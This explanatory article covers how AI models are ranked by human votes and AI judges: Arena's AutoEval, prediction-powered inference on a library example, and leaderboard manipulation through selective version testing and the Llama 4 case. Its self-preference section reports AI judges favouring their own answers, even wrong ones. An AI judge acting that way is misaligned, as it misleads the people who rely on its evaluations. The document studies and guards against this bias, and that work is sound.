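In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which uses a reward model to rank a new AI model in under an hour, before enough people have voted on it. Arena trained the reward model on millions of its visitors' votes. AutoEval then works in four steps:

1. It samples real requests from the site, each with the two answers that visitors saw.
2. The new model answers the same request, and its answer replaces one of the two.
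3. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a probability, such as 60%, which serves as the vote.
4. Arena combines these votes with people's votes on the other models and calculates a score in the usual way.

Arena labels the result as an AutoEval score and updates it once enough people have voted.

The text reward model predicted people's votes 8% to 10% more accurately than general models given instructions (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5). Newer models have since replaced these three, so the advantage may be smaller now. According to Arena, general models did worst when both answers were strong and neither was clearly better.

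Arena also trained a version on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. This is a fair test, because the reward model couldn't have learned from votes on those models. The correlation between AutoEval's ranking and the ranking from people's votes was above 0.98. Arena then checked how often AutoEval picked the better of two models:

| Gap between the models | Better model's expected win rate | AutoEval's result |
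|---|---|---|
| More than 15 points | Above 52.2% | Right every time |
| More than 10 points | Above 51.4% | Right more than 90% of the time |
| Less than 5 points | Below 50.7% | People's votes can't separate the models either |

These results are good, since a 10-point gap is small. But the top two models on Arena's ranking in late November were only 7 points apart.

### Why a correlation of 0.98 can hide mistakes at the top

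A rank correlation measures how well two rankings match over the whole list, so it can be high even when an AI judge gets the best model wrong. Suppose 40 models have a true order from 1 to 40, and the judge swaps each pair of neighbours, ranking 2 before 1 and 4 before 3. The Spearman correlation is still 0.996. If the judge instead reverses each group of four, which puts the best model fourth, the correlation is 0.98. It stays high because the judge never confuses a model near the top with one near the bottom, and those are the easiest to tell apart.

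*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) found that AI judges can produce rankings close to the human one even when they agree poorly with individual votes. The study used eight general models to judge about 25,000 comparisons of 55 models from Arena. On single comparisons, the judges' kappa with human voters was only 0.15 to 0.23, but their rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.98 with the human ranking. Each model appeared in about 900 comparisons, so many of the individual disagreements cancelled out.

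The judges did exaggerate the distances between models, placing strong models too high and weak ones too low, with an average error of 46 points. Suppose people prefer the stronger of two models only 60% of the time because tastes differ. An AI judge that detects a slight advantage and applies the same standard every time might pick the stronger model 75% of the time. It would still rank the two models correctly, but the stronger model's lead would grow from 70 points to 191.

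Collecting more AI votes doesn't correct such errors. On a test called Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5's win rate was 79.0% with one AI judge and 49.1% with another, which moved it from second place to eighth. The published margins of error were only 2 and 2.5 points, because they didn't account for the choice of judge.

A reward model trained to predict people's votes also learns their biases. If voters favour confident errors, a reward model that favours them too will predict the votes more accurately and do better on Arena's test. AutoEval uses Arena's usual ranking method, so the site can presumably adjust the predicted votes for style as it does with people's votes. But the reward model still doesn't check facts, such as whether the library's newspapers are in the basement. Its training data also reflect the tastes of Arena's visitors, which may differ from those of the library's patrons.

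People's tastes also change. Arena says a reward model has to learn from both old votes, which are plentiful, and recent ones, which reflect what people expect now.

### Do AI judges prefer their own answers?

An AI judge may favour assistant B if both run on the same language model. In September 2026, Arena published *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, which reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. For example, if people picked a model's answers 40% of the time, a 70% higher rate would be 68%.

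A good model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check the answers. They had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others. Models that were better at a task were generally also better at judging answers to it. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was correct 97% of the time.

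But when the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose that in 100 cases where only one answer is right, the judge's answer is right in 96, and it chooses its own answer in all 96 and in three of the other four. Then 96 of the 99 times it chooses itself, or 97%, it is correct. The judge is unreliable when someone needs it to notice its own mistake, even though its average is high. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before judging reduced the problem.

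A wrong answer may also win because the question is hard for the judge. A model that believes the database covers the 1920s will accept that claim from any assistant. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations with a control. They measured how likely a judge was to choose its own wrong answer over a better one. Then they replaced it with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

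| Judge and task | Chance of choosing its own wrong or weaker answer | Difference from another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| GPT-4, summaries of CNN news | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

When the researchers reproduced four earlier studies with this control, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference stayed statistically significant. On average, the control accounted for about 90% of the self-preference those studies had measured.

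The remaining 10% is spread unevenly. On factual questions, the difference rose steadily with size among the Qwen models, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. This supports Chen and colleagues' concern about strong models, though all the models in both studies are now old. For open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues also relied on other AI models to decide which answer was better.

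Studies of newer models disagree about whether AI judges favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge favoured its own answers, placing them 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the raw scores of ten judges differed in both directions. Kimi K2.6 scored its own output 1.09 points higher than others', while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other differences. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* found no detectable preference for related models in one dataset.

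Part of the conflict probably comes from differences in how the studies measure self-preference. The medical study compared each judge with other AI judges, so a model that prefers thorough answers and writes them would appear to favour itself, even if it couldn't recognise its own work. *PRIMEAPE* uses a stricter measure. It calculates how much more a judge favours a related model than people do, then subtracts the corresponding figure for six unrelated judges to remove any preference that AI judges share.

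Yang and colleagues tested 20 models as judges on pairs of answers that two other AI models had scored as nearly equal, and found that more capable models weren't generally fairer. Having the judges compare answers on one quality at a time reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

The cause matters to the library mainly because it affects the remedy. If the judge favours its own model's answers, staff can use a judge unrelated to either assistant and remove any names from the answers. If the questions are too hard for the judge, another of similar ability will probably make similar mistakes, so the original judge needs access to the catalogue, or a librarian has to check the answers.

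### Using people's votes to correct the AI judge

Staff now run their AI judge on 4,000 other pairs, drawn at random from the same kinds of requests as the first 400. It picks B in 62% of them. Taken alone, this gives a narrow 95% interval of 60.5% to 63.5%, which excludes the 55% that patrons gave B.

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a small number of human judgements with many predictions from a model, using the human ones to measure and remove the model's bias. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, applied it to the evaluation of AI models. (Despite the title, the paper has a different method from Arena's AutoEval.)

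On the 400 shared pairs, the AI judge gave B 64% and patrons gave it 55%, so the judge was 9 points too generous. Subtracting this from its result on the other pairs gives 62% − 9% = 53%. The same calculation can start from the patrons' votes:

estimate = patrons' win rate + λ × (AI judge's rate on other pairs − AI judge's rate on shared pairs)

With λ = 1, the estimate is 55% + (62% − 64%) = 53%. It moves down by two points because the AI judge preferred B slightly less often on the 4,000 pairs than on the first 400, which suggests that the first 400 happened to favor B.

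But that two-point difference is uncertain, and the AI judge often disagrees with patrons. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore allows the AI judge's weight, λ, to be less than 1. At 0 the judge has no influence, and the best value gives the smallest error.

To find it, staff need the *covariance* between patrons' choices and the AI judge's, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Both picked B in 188 of 400 pairs, or 47%. If their choices were unrelated, that would have happened in 0.55 × 0.64 = 35.2% of pairs. The covariance is the difference, 0.118. The variance of the AI judge's choices is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.2304, and the best weight is:

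λ = covariance / (variance × (1 + 400/4,000)) = 0.118 / (0.2304 × 1.1) = 0.47

The squared standard error of the estimate is:

(0.2475 − 2 × λ × 0.118 + λ² × 0.2304) / 400 + λ² × 0.2356 / 4,000

Here 0.2475 is the variance of patrons' votes (0.55 × 0.45), and 0.2356 is the variance of the AI judge's choices on the other pairs (0.62 × 0.38). This treats all votes as independent, which the library's weren't, because each patron cast ten. The results are:

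| | B's win rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrons alone | 55.0% | 2.49 points | 50.1% to 59.9% |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 53.0% | 2.58 points | 48.0% to 58.0% |
| Combined, λ = 0.47 | 54.1% | 2.19 points | 49.8% to 58.4% |

Giving the AI judge full weight makes the estimate slightly less precise than using the patrons' votes alone. At the best weight, the estimate is as precise as one from 514 patrons' votes, so the 4,000 AI judgements add as much precision as about 114 extra votes. The interval is narrower, but it now just includes 50% because the estimate moved down.

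Even an unlimited number of AI judgements would be worth only about 129 votes, because their value is limited by how well the judge predicts patrons' choices. If the judge agreed with patrons on 90% of pairs and still gave B 64%, the 4,000 judgements would be worth about 585 votes. Staff would therefore do better to improve the AI judge's instructions than to run it on more pairs. They should use separate votes to do this, since instructions fitted to the 400 pairs would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

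When Boyeau and colleagues estimated the accuracy of image-recognition models, the predictions made their human labels worth about 50% more, compared with 28% in the library's case. Their method also works with Bradley–Terry scores for several systems.

The correction is valid only if both sets of pairs come from the same population. If the 400 requests came from the enquiry desk and the 4,000 from students using the website at night, the fall from 64% to 62% could be due to differences between the two groups' requests. The judge's bias could also differ between the groups, and nobody would know because no students had voted.

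### A margin of error without new votes

Prediction-powered inference needs some human votes on the systems being evaluated, but developers often want an estimate for a new model before anyone has voted on it. Kargi and Salinas give a method for making this estimate, with a margin of error based on the AI judge's errors on earlier models.

They first deal with the exaggerated distances. The AI judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and they convert the average difference into a probability instead of a win or loss. They set the conversion using people's votes on other models. For one judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, a one-point difference counts as a 59% chance of winning and a four-point difference as 81%. Across the eight judges, this reduced the average error in models' scores from 45.9 points to 17.9 and hardly changed their order.

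They then calculate a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the score people's votes would give. For each of 27 models scored by both people's votes and the AI judge, they divide the difference between the two scores by the standard error of the AI judge's score. For a 90% interval, they sort the 27 results and take the 26th smallest. Suppose this is 8, and the AI judge gives a new model a score of 1,500 with a standard error of 5. The interval extends 8 × 5 = 40 points on either side of 1,500, from 1,460 to 1,540.

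In a test on 28 other models, the intervals contained the human score at least 92% of the time on average and were typically 74 to 143 points wide, depending on the judge. Only 26 points separated first place from tenth on Arena in late November, so an interval that wide can show that a new model is roughly competitive but not where it ranks in the top ten.

The 90% figure holds only if new models resemble the earlier ones, and even then it is an average, so it could be wrong for a particular group of models. The method also doesn't remove a judge's preference for related models. Kargi and Salinas recommend repeating the calibration when the requests or the models change. The library can't use the method for A and B because it has no records of other assistants with both kinds of score.

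### When people still have to vote

An AI judge is most useful for finding large differences. If B's supplier offers six versions, the library can use an AI judge to reject the four worst and ask patrons to compare the remaining two. Arena similarly suggests using AutoEval to choose a shortlist before a full test with human voters.

The library needs patrons' votes whenever it can't show that the AI judge matches them closely enough for the decision. It needs them to choose between A and B, because the judge's 9-point bias is larger than B's 5-point lead. It also needs them for any new group of patrons or new kind of request, since a judge checked on adults looking for books may be wrong about teenagers asking for help with homework.

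Staff should collect some new votes whenever either assistant or the AI judge changes. Kargi and Salinas note that companies can withdraw or silently update the models behind their AI judges, so the same instructions may produce different judgements next year. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) describes a method that keeps checking the AI judge against human data and goes back to using human data alone if the judge isn't accurate enough. The method still needs a steady supply of human judgements.

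Independent votes are especially important if a supplier used the same AI judge to train its assistant, because the judge's biases then affect both the assistant and the test. When a patron wants a letter to her brother, an AI judge can predict which draft most people would choose, but only she can tell which one sounds like her.

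## Protecting the measurement from manipulation

Suppose the library announces that patrons' votes will decide which assistant gets the contract. B's supplier now profits from winning votes, whether or not patrons find more newspapers. It could improve B's search, but it could also make the answers longer, or test ten versions and report only the highest score. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A rise in B's win rate is now weaker evidence of a better assistant than it was before the announcement, because it has more possible causes.

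Public rankings put far more money at stake. Arena also earns its income from some of the companies it ranks, since AI developers and other businesses pay it for detailed analyses of how models perform with its visitors. In June 2026, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualised revenue had passed $100 million. Constantin (2026) writes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this income depends on how much customers use the service, so it isn't guaranteed to recur. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October.

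When LMArena launched the paid service in 2025, it promised to rank all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". It also publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of the calculations. But they can't check the votes that LMArena keeps private. A paying developer can also learn more about what visitors like than a rival that doesn't pay.

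### The best of ten equal versions

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, each with a true score of 1,500. Arena measures each score with a standard error of 5 points, so some versions score above 1,500 by luck and others below. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors, or 7.7 points, too high. If the developer publishes only that score, the ranking overstates the model's quality even though every voter was honest.

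| Equally good versions tested | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 11.2 |

A lead of 7.7 points predicts a win rate of only 51.1%, a difference no user would notice. But the top two models on Arena in late November were 7 points apart, so a lead of this size gained by luck could decide first place. The published margin of error is also misleading, because an ordinary 95% interval around the best of ten scores contains the true score only about 78% of the time.

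Versions usually differ in quality too. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, measurement error of 5 points raises the standard deviation of the measured scores to √(10² + 5²) = 11.2. The best measured score is then about 17.2 points above the average, of which 13.8 points are real and 3.4 are luck. The developer has found a better version, at least by the tastes of Arena's visitors, but its score exaggerates how good it is.

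### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million comparisons and found that large developers were privately testing many versions of their models on Arena. Meta had 27 there in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had ten between January and March, and academic labs had none. Arena published scores only for models that became public, so a developer could keep the other results secret. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

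"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested how much chance alone could change a model's score by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

The researchers also found that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. Developers can train their models on visitors' requests. To test how much this might help, the researchers tuned three copies of a small model on training mixes with 0, 30% and 70% Arena data. The copies' win rates on 500 difficult Arena requests were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. The two trained on Arena data scored slightly lower than the other on MMLU, a general knowledge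 test.

Arena disputed most of these findings, especially how much private testing can raise a score. The paper's simulation puts the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. That matches the table above and is the better estimate of how much of the gain is due to luck. Arena regards the rest as a benefit, because testing helps developers find their best model. This is fair if the chosen version is better for people in general, but less so if it only suits Arena's visitors.

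Arena also said that the identical copies' scores differed by no more than ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But selective submission exploits ordinary noise, and a developer who published only the score of 1,069 would have gained from that noise.

Arena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. It had tested nine versions for Cohere since January, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Arena also denied having an unstated policy, citing the rules on pre-release testing it had published in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised that a future policy would explicitly allow every developer to test several versions, so smaller companies may well not have known that they could.

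The dispute over data was partly about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. The lower figure leaves out models whose weights anyone can download but which aren't fully open source. With those included, the paper's estimates add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, to give visitors a better experience. It also pointed out that the training experiment used a fixed set of requests and an AI judge, so it doesn't show how much Arena data would raise a score among human voters.

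### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, and its Maverick model went to second place on Arena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were puzzled because they didn't find it better than models ranked below it. The ranked model was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for human preference, not the one people could download.

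Arena said on 8 April that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's "interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version to the site and said it was updating its policy.

More votes would have made the experimental model's score more precise, but a buyer would still have received a different model.

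### What Arena changed

By late 2025, under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, a model's score was provisional if its developer had tested more than ten versions at the same time. It stayed provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after its release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) dropped the ten-version threshold in April. The score of any model tested anonymously is now preliminary until Arena has "enough" new votes.

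Arena's rules on model identity are also stricter. A developer that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations, which Arena has adopted only in part:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Private results go to the developer, who can withdraw an unreleased model. Tests of public models can't be stopped |
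| Limit private versions, for example to three at once | No stated number, only "our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Show models according to how uncertain their scores are | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

A developer can therefore still test many versions and publish one score. The new votes should remove much of the luck from that score, but readers don't learn how many versions the developer tried.

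### Dishonest votes and entries

Outsiders can also distort a ranking, even if its operator is impartial. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models to simulate dishonest votes, requests chosen to favour one model, and extra entries that shift the scores of others. Each could raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and all three together could raise it by up to 45.

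Those are the largest gains, and many were much smaller. Extra entries typically raised a model by one to seven places. The simulations of votes and requests allowed up to 10,000 additional votes, about 10% of the total, but gains of two or three places needed less than 2%.

The same percentages would be much harder to reach on the live site. Its text ranking had over nine million votes in November 2026, so 10% would be more than 900,000 votes. An attacker would also have to get past the operator's checks, which don't apply to simulated votes added to an old file. The study is good evidence that the scoring method is vulnerable, but it doesn't show that anyone has manipulated Arena in these ways.

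### Register the versions and publish every result

The simplest defence against selective submission is to list what will be tested before anyone votes. The library asks B's supplier to name every version it wants to test, including each one's settings and any hidden instructions. Staff also write down the number of comparisons, the main question and how they will choose a winner. This stops the supplier from leaving out losing versions and staff from switching to a measure because they prefer its result.

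Registration also lets the library check whether the version it receives is the one that was tested. After installation, staff can give B the shared requests again and have judges compare the new answers with those from the test, without telling the judges which are which. If the version is the same, each set should win about half the time. With 200 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the check would reveal a large change but could easily miss a small one.

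When a developer publishes all its results, readers can estimate how much of the best score is luck:

estimated true score = average + (1 − standard error² / variance of the scores) × (best score − average)

Suppose ten versions average 1,500 points, the best scores 1,517, and the variance of the ten scores is 125. If each score has a standard error of 5, the corrected estimate for the best version is 1,500 + (1 − 25/125) × 17 = 1,513.6. If the variance were only 25, chance could explain all the differences, and the estimate for every version would be 1,500. Ten scores give only a rough estimate of the variance, but the correction is still better than using the best score uncorrected.

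Developers can reasonably object that early results could reveal to rivals what they are working on, and Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses. A site could release the other scores under codenames once the chosen model is public. Publishing even just the number of versions tested would help, since readers could use a table like the one above to look up the likely excess in the chosen model's score.

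### Limit the entries

A limit of three versions would cut the average excess from 7.7 points to 4.2. But if the limit applies only to versions tested at the same time, a developer could test three new ones each week, or 27 in nine weeks. The limit should therefore cover all versions a developer tests before a release.

Limits also stop developers from collecting extra data. When Singh and colleagues went from one private version to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A low limit can be unfair to a company that has many distinct models, so a site could allow more entries if the company publishes all their scores.

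Limits on near-identical public models are also useful because each entrant can affect the scores of the others.

### Screen the votes

A few dishonest judges can badly distort a small evaluation. Suppose A and B are equally good, but four of the library's 40 judges have ties to B's supplier and pick B in all ten of their comparisons. They give B 40 votes, and the other 36 judges split their 360 votes evenly. B wins 220 of 400, the same result the library got.

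The library should choose its own judges instead of accepting volunteers from a supplier, ask them about any connection to either company, and give each judge the same number of comparisons. Staff can also recalculate the result leaving out one judge at a time. This shows whether one person decided the outcome, though it won't reveal a group of four working together.

Public sites can't choose their visitors, so they need other protections. Arena's *FAQ* explains that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. A site can also limit how much any one person contributes and investigate unusual voting patterns, but some unusual voters are honest people with uncommon needs.

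Screening votes can itself be used to manipulate the result, so the people who do it should set the rules in advance and apply them without seeing which system benefits. They should also report how many votes they removed and give the result with and without those votes.

### Balance the tasks

The mix of requests can change a score even if every vote is honest. Suppose B wins 70% of comparisons about old newspapers and 50% of all others. If a quarter of the requests are about old newspapers, B's win rate is 55%. If B's supplier raises that share to half by encouraging local historians to take part, B's win rate rises to 60%, although neither assistant has changed.

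The library can prevent this by using its enquiry desk records to fix each topic's weight in advance. If newspapers count for a quarter of the score, B stays at 55% however many historians turn up. Staff should also report each topic separately, because a patron who only wants old newspapers should care about the 70%.

The mix of requests can change without manipulation. Singh and colleagues found that Russian requests grew from 1% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Fixed weights would have kept scores comparable over that period but given little weight to a large new group of users. An evaluator should review the weights on a schedule and publish scores under both the old and new weights.

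### Test the winner again

The most reliable way to keep luck from inflating the best version's score is to choose that version with one set of votes and measure it with another. The new votes weren't used to make the choice, so lucky votes in the first set don't affect the final score.

Adding the new votes to the old ones is less effective. If the score of the best of ten versions is on average 7.7 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 2,000 votes reduce the excess only to 7.7 × 3,000/5,000 = 4.6 points. Adding 27,000 votes instead of 2,000 would reduce it to below 1 point. A score based only on the 2,000 new votes would have no such excess, though its margin of error would be wider.

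The requests should also be new. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received from Arena in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, so a developer who has one month's requests has already seen part of the next month's test. The library should set aside some requests that no supplier has seen and use them only for the final comparison.

Collecting more votes from the same kind of people won't show whether a developer has tuned a model to their tastes, because a model tuned to please Arena's visitors will please the next thousand visitors too. The library needs votes from its own patrons, along with checks on whether the answers are right.

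### Questions to ask about a published score

- Is the tested model the same one that people can use or buy, with the same settings and hidden instructions?
- How many versions did the developer test, and where are the other scores?
- Does the score include the votes that the developer used to choose this version?
- Who voted, what did they ask for, and do they resemble the people who will use the system?
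- Did anyone change the mix of requests, the scoring method or the rules for removing votes after seeing results?
- How large is the lead in win rate, and is it larger than its margin of error?
- Did the developer train on requests or votes from the same site?
- Who paid for the evaluation, and could they have stopped its publication?
- Did anyone check whether the winning answers were correct and helped the people who chose them?
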